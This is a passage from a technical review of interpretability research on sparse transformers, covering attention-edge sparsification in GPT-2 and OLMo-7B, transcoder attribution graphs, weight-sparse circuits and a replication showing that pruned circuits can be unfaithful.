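The reference graph describes the scene, but interpretability researchers want a graph that is faithful to the network. If a transformer uses the score to predict the ball, an attention pattern with an arrow from the score to the ball is faithful to the network, even though the score has no influence on the ball. In these experiments, the penalty makes the network rely on fewer irrelevant objects, which brings the network's graph closer to the reference graph.

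Lei and colleagues also measured how quickly the models adapt when the rules change. During training, SPARTAN receives an extra token for each changed version of the environment, and the edges from this token indicate which objects the change affects. To adapt to a new version, it keeps its weights fixed and adjusts only this token, using five example sequences. SPARTAN had the lowest error in each comparison, including on new combinations of changes, such as gravity on the left side together with a changed bounce off the paddles. However, the ordinary transformer adapted by fine-tuning its weights, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of sparse edges.

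### Whether the sparsest graph is the true one

The results show that sparse graphs can resemble the true ones, but Lei and colleagues do not prove when this must happen. They build on earlier work with theoretical guarantees, but claim no guarantees for scenes whose objects vary from one sample to the next. Such proofs concern identifiability, which means that the data and assumptions allow only one answer.

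Baumgartner and colleagues prove a related result about hidden properties of a system, such as the masses of colliding objects. Suppose one hidden property affects only object 1 and another affects only object 2, so there are two arrows from properties to objects. A model could instead store half the sum of the properties and half their difference, and still predict perfectly. But each object would then depend on both stored numbers, so the model would need four arrows. If the model can use no more arrows than the true system, it has to keep the two properties separate.

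The result holds only if the true system is sparse enough. In a system where everything affects everything, mixing the properties adds no arrows, so counting arrows cannot rule out mixing. Local graphs relax this requirement because two masses that each affect many objects over a whole recording can still be told apart if they act at different moments, as in separate collisions.

Baumgartner and colleagues assume that the model reproduces the system exactly and has no more arrows than the true graph. In practice, they replace both conditions with terms in the training loss because nobody can enforce them directly. Their theorem is about the arrows from hidden properties to objects, so it doesn't establish that SPARTAN's arrows between objects are correct.

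Finding causes may not require a penalty. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) argues that, under certain assumptions and with unlimited data, an ordinary forecasting transformer identifies causes without explicit sparsity, although sparsity helps when data is limited. The paper infers causes from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input would alter the prediction, because attention weights become misleading once several layers have mixed the tokens. Lei and colleagues obtained the ordinary transformer's graph only by thresholding its attention, so a gradient-based graph from the same transformer would be a useful additional control. The removal test suggests that this graph would still include some irrelevant objects, since the transformer's predictions depended on them.

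All of these comparisons also rely on tokens that correspond to objects. In Pong and CREATE, Lei and colleagues used the simulator's masks to cut each object out of the image and encoded it separately. Without the masks, a model would have to discover the objects itself, and a token that mixed the ball with a paddle would make any edge to it ambiguous. Lei and colleagues leave to future work whether sparsity could help a model separate the objects. In traffic, the dataset already lists each vehicle's position, heading and velocity. Text also comes divided into tokens, but a single idea often spans several, and no simulator supplies the correct edges between words.

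## Sparsifying the attention of GPT-2 and OLMo-7B after training

Text has no reference graph to compare learned edges with, so Draye and colleagues judged their sparse language models by how well they still predict text and how small a circuit is enough for a particular task. They further trained two already trained models with gates on the attention edges, while the GECO controller held each model's loss near a target.

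### The cost in accuracy

Draye and colleagues trained all the weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 64-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They further trained OLMo-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, on 512-token passages from Dolma, its original training dataset. To save memory, they trained OLMo-7B with LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a smaller correction to each. The corrections covered the MLPs as well as attention, so the MLPs could adapt to the loss of edges. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B, each on only one Nvidia H100 processor.

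| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Perplexity before and after | 32.5, 33.1 | 9.4, 9.8 |
| Attention edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Perplexity is exp(loss). A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose by about 2% in GPT-2 and 5% in OLMo-7B, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it describes the models as retaining their original loss. These increases are small, but averages don't show how they are spread across tokens. The rise of 0.047 in OLMo-7B's loss could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or a rise of 0.47 on one token in ten. OLMo-7B performed about as well as before on a range of standard benchmarks, which makes a large, concentrated decline less likely on the skills they cover.

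Sparsity may increase GPT-2's loss by more than the table shows. OpenAI trained the original on much longer passages, so further training on 64-token passages could lower its loss even without a penalty. The right comparison would be with a dense GPT-2 given the same extra training. This matters less for OLMo-7B, because its extra training used its original training data.

### How few edges remain

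The two percentages are similar, but the numbers of edges are very different. The sparse GPT-2 opens about 5 edges per head on each passage, or roughly 660 in the whole model. On 512 tokens, OLMo-7B opens about 580 edges per head, out of 131,328 possible if each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Across 32 layers of 32 heads, that is about 590,000 edges.

Draye and colleagues do not state whether their percentages are of these possible pairs or of the full grid, which also includes the pairs where a token would read from a later one. If they mean the full grid, these counts roughly double.

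In a preliminary experiment with still longer texts, Draye and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on five billion tokens with a context window of 8,192. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges. The comparison of the three models below assumes that the percentages refer to possible pairs and that texts fill the window.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
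|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per text | 64 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Share of edges open | 0.22% | 0.44% | about 0.4% |
| Open edges per head | 5 | 580 | 134,000 |
| Open edges per head and query | 0.07 | 1.1 | 16 |

If the share of edges stays constant, each position reads from more tokens as the text gets longer. In GPT-2, a typical head reads nothing at most positions. In OLMo-7B, a typical head reads from slightly more than one token per position, so top-k attention with k = 1 would leave about as many edges, though it would spread them evenly over the heads. A person can look through the five edges of a GPT-2 head, but not 590,000 edges for a page of text. The larger models can only become readable through their circuits for particular tasks.

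OLMo-7B may use more edges per query because its passages are longer, it is a more capable model, or its training stopped early. The controller was still slowly raising the penalty while the loss stayed at its target, so further training might have closed more gates. Counting OLMo-7B's open edges on 64-token passages would show how much of the difference comes from length.

Some of the edges the penalty removed were probably useless, like some of the standard adder's scattered attention. In its later layers, ordinary GPT-2 sends much of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Draye and colleagues found that this sink almost disappears from layer 5 onwards in the sparse model, where a head can attend to nothing. The fall from 100% to 0.22% of edges therefore overstates how much the training simplified the computation, since many of the original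 edges carried nothing useful.

The long-context experiment also tested whether the sparse Llama could find a piece of information hidden in a long text. On two such tasks, the dense version scored 91.8% and 92.5%, and the sparse one scored 91.9% and 92.2%. This is encouraging, and the dense version is a better control than the original GPT-2 because it had the same extra training as the sparse one. But finding one hidden item requires few edges. Counting how often a word occurs in 8,192 tokens could require thousands, so the penalty might reduce accuracy more on such a task. Draye and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and leave tasks that need very dense attention to future work.

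### Smaller circuits for the same tasks

To compare circuits, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts. One pair begins "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which a model should complete with a number above 63. The corrupted prompt has 1301 instead of 1363, so numbers from 02 upwards become acceptable. The search for a circuit works as follows:

1. Measure how strongly the model prefers correct answers to wrong ones on the original prompt.
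2. Replace the activation of one component with its value on the corrupted prompt, and record how far the preference falls. This is the component's score.
3. Repeat for every component and rank them by score.
4. Keep the top k components and fix all the others at zero or at their average activation.
5. Find the smallest k that preserves 90% of the preference.

They ran the search once with whole attention heads as components and once with single attention edges.

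In the simplest task, GPT-2 receives a string of letters followed by the same string without its last letter, and must predict the missing letter. Language models do this with induction heads. When a token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's score. Ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads to reach the 90% threshold, while the sparse model needed 9. Those 9 heads also had cleaner attention patterns, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

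An induction head should look back a fixed distance on this prompt, because the second string repeats the first exactly. But a head that always looked back the same number of tokens, whatever they were, would show the same pattern. Adding a few letters between the two strings would distinguish them, because only the induction head would adjust its distance. The other head would copy the wrong letter.

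The other GPT-2 tasks were the one with years and a name task, in which the model chooses between two names, as in "Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to". The OLMo-7B tasks were longer versions of the name task and a programming task in which the model completes a function's documentation with the right argument name. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

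The penalty guarantees some of the reduction in circuit edges. One name prompt, "While John and Emma were working at the office, John gave a pen to", has about 15 tokens, which gives GPT-2 17,280 possible edges. The sparse model opens about ten edges per token across all its heads, or roughly 150 for this prompt. A circuit can't contain more edges than are open, so even a poor search would return a small circuit in the sparse model, while a search in the dense model could return thousands of edges. It would be useful to know what fraction of the open edges each circuit needs.

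The reduction in heads is smaller, but it is better evidence that the computation became simpler. The penalty is the same for five edges in one head as for one edge in each of five heads, so it doesn't directly encourage using fewer heads. Some heads still drop out automatically because their gates never open on a given prompt.

### How far the sizes depend on the search

Ranking components by their individual effects can make a dense circuit look larger than it is. Heads that back each other up rank low, so the search has to go far down the list to include them. Some of the 61 heads in the copy circuit may be there only because they ranked above a head that the circuit needs. The comparison therefore measures both how simple each model is and how well this kind of search works on it. Researchers who have to use such a search still benefit from a model on which it works better.

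Different searches can find circuits of quite different sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared two methods on dense models, with edges defined as links between components. The gradient-based method needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as Conmy and colleagues' search to reach comparable faithfulness. This difference is about as large as the reduction in heads between dense and sparse models. It is much too small to explain a 97-fold reduction in edges, but it could matter for tasks with reductions at the lower end of the range.

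In their main results, Draye and colleagues also ranked the components separately for each prompt. This identifies the components that one prompt needs, but another prompt for the same task may need different ones. If ten prompts each required a different set of nine heads, a person would have to understand more than nine heads to predict the model's behaviour on the task. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for single prompts from circuits for whole tasks, which are found by averaging scores over many prompts to reduce noise. Draye and colleagues report circuits for whole tasks in an appendix, and these also tend to be smaller in the sparse models.

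It is less clear whether sparse models reuse the same parts from one prompt to the next. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined models from Gao and colleagues, including two with most of their weights at zero. The circuits still differed between prompt templates, with little overlap. Those models have sparse weights and ordinary attention, so the result may not apply to models with sparse attention, but it does show that a sparse model can use several circuits for what looks like a single task.

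Twenty prompts per task is a small sample, but it is enough to support a 97-fold difference. I am more concerned about the prompts' lack of variety. They are generated from templates by changing the names, so they show little about how a circuit behaves in natural text.

The choice of replacement value also matters. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and average activations for each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. This helps both models, but the dense and sparse results may come from different replacements. A sparse head normally outputs zero when its gates are closed, while a dense head rarely does. Average activations preserve whatever the prompts have in common. In the name task, the average could already contain the information that a name comes next, so the circuit could leave out the heads that work this out. Using activations from other prompts would be a stricter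 test, as it was for Quirke and colleagues' adders. Results for each type of replacement would show whether the ratios depend on that choice.

All of these measurements come from one research group, and there seems to be no independent replication. The survey by Barez and colleagues, including Draye, describes the results favourably but does not test them.

### Following features through attention

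Heads and edges show where information moves but not what it is about. For this, Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP that is easier to interpret. It converts the MLP's input h into a long list of numbers,

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then reconstructs the MLP's output from z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active entries, so only a few entries are above zero on any token. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognisable concept, such as large size. The GPT-2 transcoders have 24,576 features per layer, 32 times the length of the model's own vectors.

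In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through the network then needs only one feature instead of a copy in every layer.

Once transcoders have replaced the MLPs, a researcher can draw an attribution graph for a prompt. Its nodes are mainly active features, and a link between two of them shows how strongly one pushes the other up or down. If the features belong to different tokens, this influence has to pass through attention, possibly through dozens of heads at once. To find out which ones, Draye and colleagues first compute the strength of the link,

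a = f J g

where f is the vector that the source feature writes, g is the vector that the target feature reads, and the matrix J describes how the network carries a signal from one to the other when the attention pattern stays fixed. They then block all paths through one head and compute the strength again. If it falls from 10 to 6, that head mediates 4. A path through two heads counts towards both, so the heads' scores can add up to more than the total.

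They did this for ten graphs from each of the two GPT-2 models, on tasks that included names and years. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of a link. Analysing one graph took minutes instead of hours, because pairs with closed gates need no computation. There is no such evidence for OLMo-7B, because training transcoders for it would have taken too much compute.

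The transcoders also give some evidence that the penalty did not merely move complexity into the MLPs. For both models, they reached a replacement score above 80%, so most of the influence on the output passed through features rather than reconstruction errors. If the sparse model's MLPs had become much more complicated, transcoders of the same size should have had more trouble imitating them. Comparing how many features each model activates on the same prompts would be a more direct test.

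### The opposite of "large"

For example, GPT-2 should complete the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "* with "small". After pruning, the sparse model's graph for this prompt has 82 features. Most belong to one of four clusters, which Draye and colleagues associate with opposition, size, words in quotation marks and the answer "small".

The size features at the word "large" link directly to the answer. Five query-key pairs, each in a different late-layer head, account for 80% of this connection. They work in parallel, all reading from "large" and writing to the final quotation mark. In the dense model, more than forty heads account for the same share.

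With only five pairs to examine, Draye and colleagues could also study why these heads read from "large". The features that most affect the queries respond to quotation marks at the end of the prompt, and those that most affect the keys concern size and opposition. (The table for one of the heads has the two columns swapped, which cannot be right, because a key at "large" cannot depend on a later token.) On their account, the network computes at "large" that an opposite is needed, this causes the five heads to attend there, and their value and output matrices turn the representation of "large" into one of "small".

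This account is much more specific than a list of important heads, and it can be tested. If the five heads convert adjectives into their opposites, they should also carry the answer when the prompt asks for the opposite of "hot". If opposition affects only whether the edges open, forcing them open on *A synonym of "large" is "* should push the model towards "small". Closing them on the original prompt should reduce the model's preference for "small". This last test needs no transcoder, so it would check the attribution graph against the sparse model itself.

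The feature labels are also less precise than the neat clusters make them seem. One feature in the opposition cluster responds to "wider" in phrases such as "the wider region". The feature fits because the cluster also covers comparison, but someone who knew only the label would have trouble predicting when the feature activates.

### When a transcoder skips a step

Such graphs warrant caution for a more general reason. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs while misrepresenting how the network computes them.

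The researchers built a small network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer does the work for the two XORs, and the second combines them. The transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly, but it used no features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. The graph therefore showed one step where the network takes two. Ordinary transcoders, which each write to a single layer, recovered the second step.

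The penalty on active features explains the shortcut. An active feature in a later layer adds to the penalty, while letting an existing feature write to more layers increases it only a little. The usual penalty depends on the length of the feature's output vectors joined into one. Writing with equal strength to four layers therefore doubles the penalty for writing to one, rather than quadrupling it. The transcoders of Draye and colleagues use a penalty of this kind.

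The online write-up of the same work reports signs of the problem in language models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders did not show this imbalance. In Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder gave different explanations of how the model continues a well-known software licence. One graph looked like pure memorisation, while the other included general grammar rules. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows which explanation is right, and they did not examine attention layers.

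The direct links from "large" to "small" could be a shortcut of this kind. The real network might first form an intermediate concept in an MLP, a step the transcoder skips. The comparison between the models is somewhat safer because the same bias affects both graphs, though perhaps not equally. A link from an early layer to a late one crosses more attention layers, and in the dense model each of these adds many heads that could mediate it. Skipped steps could therefore exaggerate the dense model's complexity. Repeating the analysis with single-layer transcoders would show whether the 16-fold difference remains.

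### Whether the sparse model explains the original

Even a perfect explanation of sparse GPT-2 might not describe ordinary GPT-2. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two models on the name and year tasks and found that 40–50% were the same. They do not say how many heads they compared, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Two random selections of 10 heads from 144 would share about 7% on average, but two selections of 61 would share about 42%. An overlap of 40–50% is therefore strong evidence of shared structure if they compared only a few heads, but almost no evidence if they compared many.

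Tied scores are another difficulty. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. Under a fixed rule for breaking ties, their lists of the top ten heads had an overlap of 0.67 on one set of examples, which corresponds to eight shared heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. The overlap between the models' connections was 0.16, about the same as chance. Sparse GPT-2 probably has many ties as well, because heads that stay closed on both prompts of a pair all score zero.

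Draye and colleagues also compared individual attention edges on 300 passages. For each sparse head, they counted the open edges and selected the same number of edges with the largest attention weights in the matching dense head. The two sets shared only 5–10% of their edges, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. With about five open edges per head, that is roughly one shared edge for every two to four heads.

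This comparison may understate the similarity. Many heads in the dense model's later layers attend mainly to the start of the text, so their largest weights go to an attention sink that the sparse model no longer uses. Large weights are also not necessarily the important ones. Ranking the dense edges by their effect on the output would be fairer but would take much more computation.

Draye and colleagues reply that they intend to reorganise the original circuits, because they consider those circuits too spread out to interpret. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to build interpretable models, but it also means that auditing the sparse model cannot replace auditing the original.

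Suppose an auditor wants to know whether OLMo-7B uses applicants' names when it assesses loan applications. If the sparse version has an edge that carries the name to the answer, the auditor has a specific hypothesis to test by patching the same head in the original, which could save a lot of searching. The auditor would learn much less from finding no such edge, because loan applications are rare in general text and the penalty may have removed a route that matters only for them. The term that keeps the sparse model's predictions close to the original's may not prevent this, since it acts only on the training text.

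A developer could avoid the problem by deploying the sparse model, so that the auditor examines the system that people use. This would not make the model faster, because the gates require extra operations that make its attention slightly slower than FlashAttention, a standard efficient implementation. The developer would also have to repeat any safety tests done on the original model, since similar benchmark scores do not guarantee similar behaviour on the inputs those tests cover.

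## Sparse weights and sparse neurons, and whether small circuits are faithful

The attention-edge penalty acts on connections between tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restrict the weights. Each weight connects one part of the network to another, so if most weights are zero, each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs. The circuits can then be small enough to draw in full. However, a later replication found that some circuits of this kind look convincing but misdescribe the network.

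### Training with most weights at zero

Instead of charging for each weight, Gao and colleagues fix the number of non-zero weights themselves:

1. Update all the weights as in ordinary training.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest entries, ignoring their sign, and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, keeping fewer entries as training goes on, until the number reaches its target about halfway through.

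A weight at zero still receives a gradient, so it can become non-zero again if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. The models also restrict activations, passing on only the largest quarter at many points.

They also tried an L0 penalty with random gates on the weights. On a toy language task, it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. With a strong penalty, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. Lei and colleagues' object models similarly lost all their connections when the penalty was too high.

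If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both, because the same connections are spread over more neurons. But wider models need more compute. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

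### From a model to a circuit

A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge here is a single non-zero weight, so a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. To find the circuit for a task, they give every node a switch and train the switches to minimise

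task loss + weight × number of nodes kept

while the model's own weights stay fixed. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation over the training text. The search looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. It finds much smaller circuits than a ranking of nodes by their estimated individual effects.

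The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that predict code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges at any given task loss. To test whether the circuits were necessary, they also switched off only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

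1. The first MLP computes two signals for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The last token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result favours a closing double mark and a negative result favours a single one.

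In this circuit, the head's query is constant and its key responds to both kinds of mark, so a sparse attention pattern should look much the same for either. The sparse weights add to this by showing that the value conveys the type of mark.

However, the circuit only partly describes its components. The two neurons and two attention channels at its centre have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. In the circuit for nested lists, the six main channels have 283 edges, and the simplified description leaves out further components with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think they could have traced the first circuit without knowing the task in advance, but probably not the second.

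### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In February 2026, a researcher on Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the main experiment with models trained on short English stories. The models were tested on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Many of the circuits looked easy to interpret.

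The researcher then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models do. Earlier work had found that a well-chosen mask can make even a network with random weights perform well on vision tasks, so a search for a good circuit might build a mechanism that the model never used.

The first check used a nonsense task in which the target word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, so the right continuation of "when Leo smiled," was "is". No training text follows this pattern. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

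The number of possible circuits makes this less surprising. There are more than 10⁷⁸ ways to choose 30 nodes from a network of 5,000, and the search succeeds if it finds just one in which some trace of the name's gender happens to affect the scores of "is" and "when". The difference between 10 and 30 nodes is somewhat reassuring, and it suggests that reporting the size of a nonsense circuit alongside every real one would be a useful control. If the two are about the same size, the real circuit's small size is no evidence that the model uses it.

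The researcher then compared attention patterns in the full model and in a pruned circuit for the pronoun task. One head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in the circuit it attends equally to every token because pruning removed all its query and key nodes. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, but it omits the step in which the model finds the name.

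Individual nodes also played different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. One node in a circuit for the two-name task was negative for female names after pruning, but in the full model it was positive for male names. Another appeared to detect questions in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. A necessity test could miss such changes, because removing a node may damage the full model even if the node does something different there than in the circuit.

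The clearest failure came from the task with two names. A typical prompt is "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right answer, "him", matches the first name. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them equally well:

| Names in order | Match the first name | Use the opposite of the second name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
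| Mia, Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo, Peter | him | her | him |
| Mia, Rita | her | him | her |

The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the names differed in gender and 0.81 when they didn't, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender, as the second rule predicts. Other runs found circuits that generalised properly.

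The problem is partly in the prompts, because both rules give the same answers on them. Adding pairs of names with the same gender would fix this case. But a researcher who doesn't yet know how a model works can't anticipate every such ambiguity, and the pruning method doesn't favour the rule that the model uses.

### How pruning can cheat

One loophole is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a layer reads it. This can let a circuit give a confident answer with only a small share of the full model's evidence. Suppose the full model's final vector has length 50, with a component of 5 in the direction of the right answer. Normalising the vector to length 1 reduces that component to 0.1. If pruning cuts the component from 5 to 0.5, but removes so much else that the whole vector has length 1, the component is still 0.5 after normalisation, five times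 as large as in the full model.

The replication tested this by running the pruned circuit with the full model's scaling factors. The circuits became much larger at the same loss. They did better on pairs of names with the same gender in the larger of two sparse models, but worse in the smaller one. Normalisation therefore partly explains why the circuits were small, but using the full model's scaling factors doesn't reliably make them faithful.

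Effects that cancel are another loophole. Suppose three nodes add 3, 2 and −5 to the score of an answer. Removing all three leaves the score unchanged, so they look irrelevant, even though each matters by itself. A search that can remove thousands of nodes has many chances to find such combinations.

Researchers who decompose networks into simpler components have proposed removing random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes instead of all of them at once. In the example, removing only the third node would raise the score by 5 and expose the problem. A stricter version uses an adversary, a second search for the subset whose removal does the most damage. Without limits, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. One solution is to make it use the same subset for every prompt in a batch.

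Gao and colleagues recognised that their test was incomplete and said that full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing, a procedure that replaces each irrelevant node's activation with one from other text and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. Their circuits don't fully pass this test. They defend using average activations by arguing that putting a network into an unnatural state should harm its performance much more often than help it. That is reasonable for a state chosen at random, but pruning searches specifically for states that help, as the nonsense task illustrates.

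However, the replication does not directly test their circuits. It set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average activations because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, but they would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The two sets of models also differ in training data and tasks.

The circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand have better support than the 16-fold average, which depends on automatic pruning across all the tasks. Their account of the bracket counter correctly predicted the failure on long lists. It also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the full model close a simple list as if it were nested. A circuit that followed the wrong pronoun rule would fail this kind of test.

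The replication concludes that the pruning algorithm is at fault and takes no position on whether sparse training is promising. It recommends finding a pruning method that passes a good test of faithfulness, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Draye and colleagues find their attention-edge circuits by ranking components by their effects in the intact model, which is less likely to produce unfaithful circuits than training a mask to lower the task loss. But their method also removes everything below the cut-off at once, so rescaling and cancellation could still affect the result.

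### When does a single weight matter?

One way to avoid these problems is to change only one weight and leave everything else alone. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for weights in the MLPs, using text like the models' training data instead of prompts for a single task. For each weight, they asked whether a short rule could predict where in a text it matters:

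1. Set the weight to zero and find the positions where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these positions, with the words around them, to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions.
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns.
4. Restore it only where the rule does not apply. Little accuracy should return.

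Suppose removing a weight raises the average loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0009, the other positions account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 10%, so here it is 90%. A weight passes if it scores at least 75% and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, "always" would be a successful rule for every weight.

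For one weight in the quotation-mark model, the rule that the current token is "import" or "from" passes the test easily. Restoring the weight at those tokens recovers essentially the whole effect, and restoring it elsewhere recovers none.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the rules on text that the rule-writing model had not seen. The strictest measure uses ten separate samples of such text and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high. These are the shares of non-zero weights that pass:

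| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (the replication) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (the replication) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives 12–31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The two short-story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. On the strictest measure, the sparse one has about six times as many interpretable weights as the other. The absolute percentages are less certain because they varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the models stayed the same.

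These results support sparse training without relying on pruned circuits. However, at least 85% of the non-zero weights fail the strictest test, so much remains unexplained. Some of these weights may follow rules that are hard to express in terms of nearby words. For example, one weight in the quotation-mark circuit matters inside an open string. Its best rule scored −0.98 using only the current token, but 0.83 when tokens up to eight positions back were also included.

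A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. For example, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine input weights with separate rules, some for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits. The rules help a researcher see how the neuron recognises numbers, but they don't explain what the network uses the neuron for. Removing one weight at a time can also miss backups, where another part of the network makes up for the missing weight.

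### Sparse connections inside a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse weights to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, plus maps that translate activations between the two models at every layer. In one test on a double-quoted string, they edited the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of producing a closing single quotation mark. A similar edit for the colon after "while True" had a weaker effect. These early results are more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in important heads between sparse and dense GPT-2.

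Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs, computes one number and writes it to a few outputs. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix of ones has 16 connections, but one unit that adds up the four inputs and sends the total to all four outputs produces the same outputs with 8. Real matrices rarely factor this neatly, so the method fixes the number of non-zero entries in A and B and searches for the factors that best reproduce the original outputs on sample text.

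The researchers compared their units with the features of transcoders, which Draye and colleagues used as substitutes for MLPs. They replaced one MLP matrix at a time in several models, including Qwen3.5-27B. When the replacements predicted text equally well, the sparse factors needed fewer edges to preserve or destroy performance on the tasks. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the method limits the edges of each unit, while a transcoder feature can connect to every input and output. But the sparse factors' circuits also generally had fewer units, which the limit on edges doesn't guarantee.

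As a control, Yan and colleagues factorised a matrix exactly into dense factors. The circuits built from these factors needed more edges than the sparse circuits, so splitting a matrix into units isn't enough to make circuits small.

They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, keeping 26.77 million non-zero weights. The errors accumulated and the loss rose to 3.90. Further training of the non-zero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained with sparse weights from scratch. The factorised model used 20.6 million tokens of text, while the model trained from scratch used 2.88 billion. The two models' circuits were similar in size on two tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits of the model trained from scratch barely harmed performance or improved it, while the factorised model's circuits remained necessary.

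This doesn't show that decomposition is better than the original sparse training method, because the comparison model had only about 68% of its weights at zero, far fewer than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and lacked their restriction on activations. A good average loss also doesn't prove that the replacement works like the original GPT-2, especially after further training on next-token prediction. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that other settings could produce different units for the same matrix. Their method makes it easy to propose a circuit in a dense model, but researchers still need to test it on the original weights.

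### Keeping only a few neurons active

A network can have few connections while many of its neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restrict the neurons directly. In each MLP of their five-layer model, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons pass on a signal for any token. The rest output zero:

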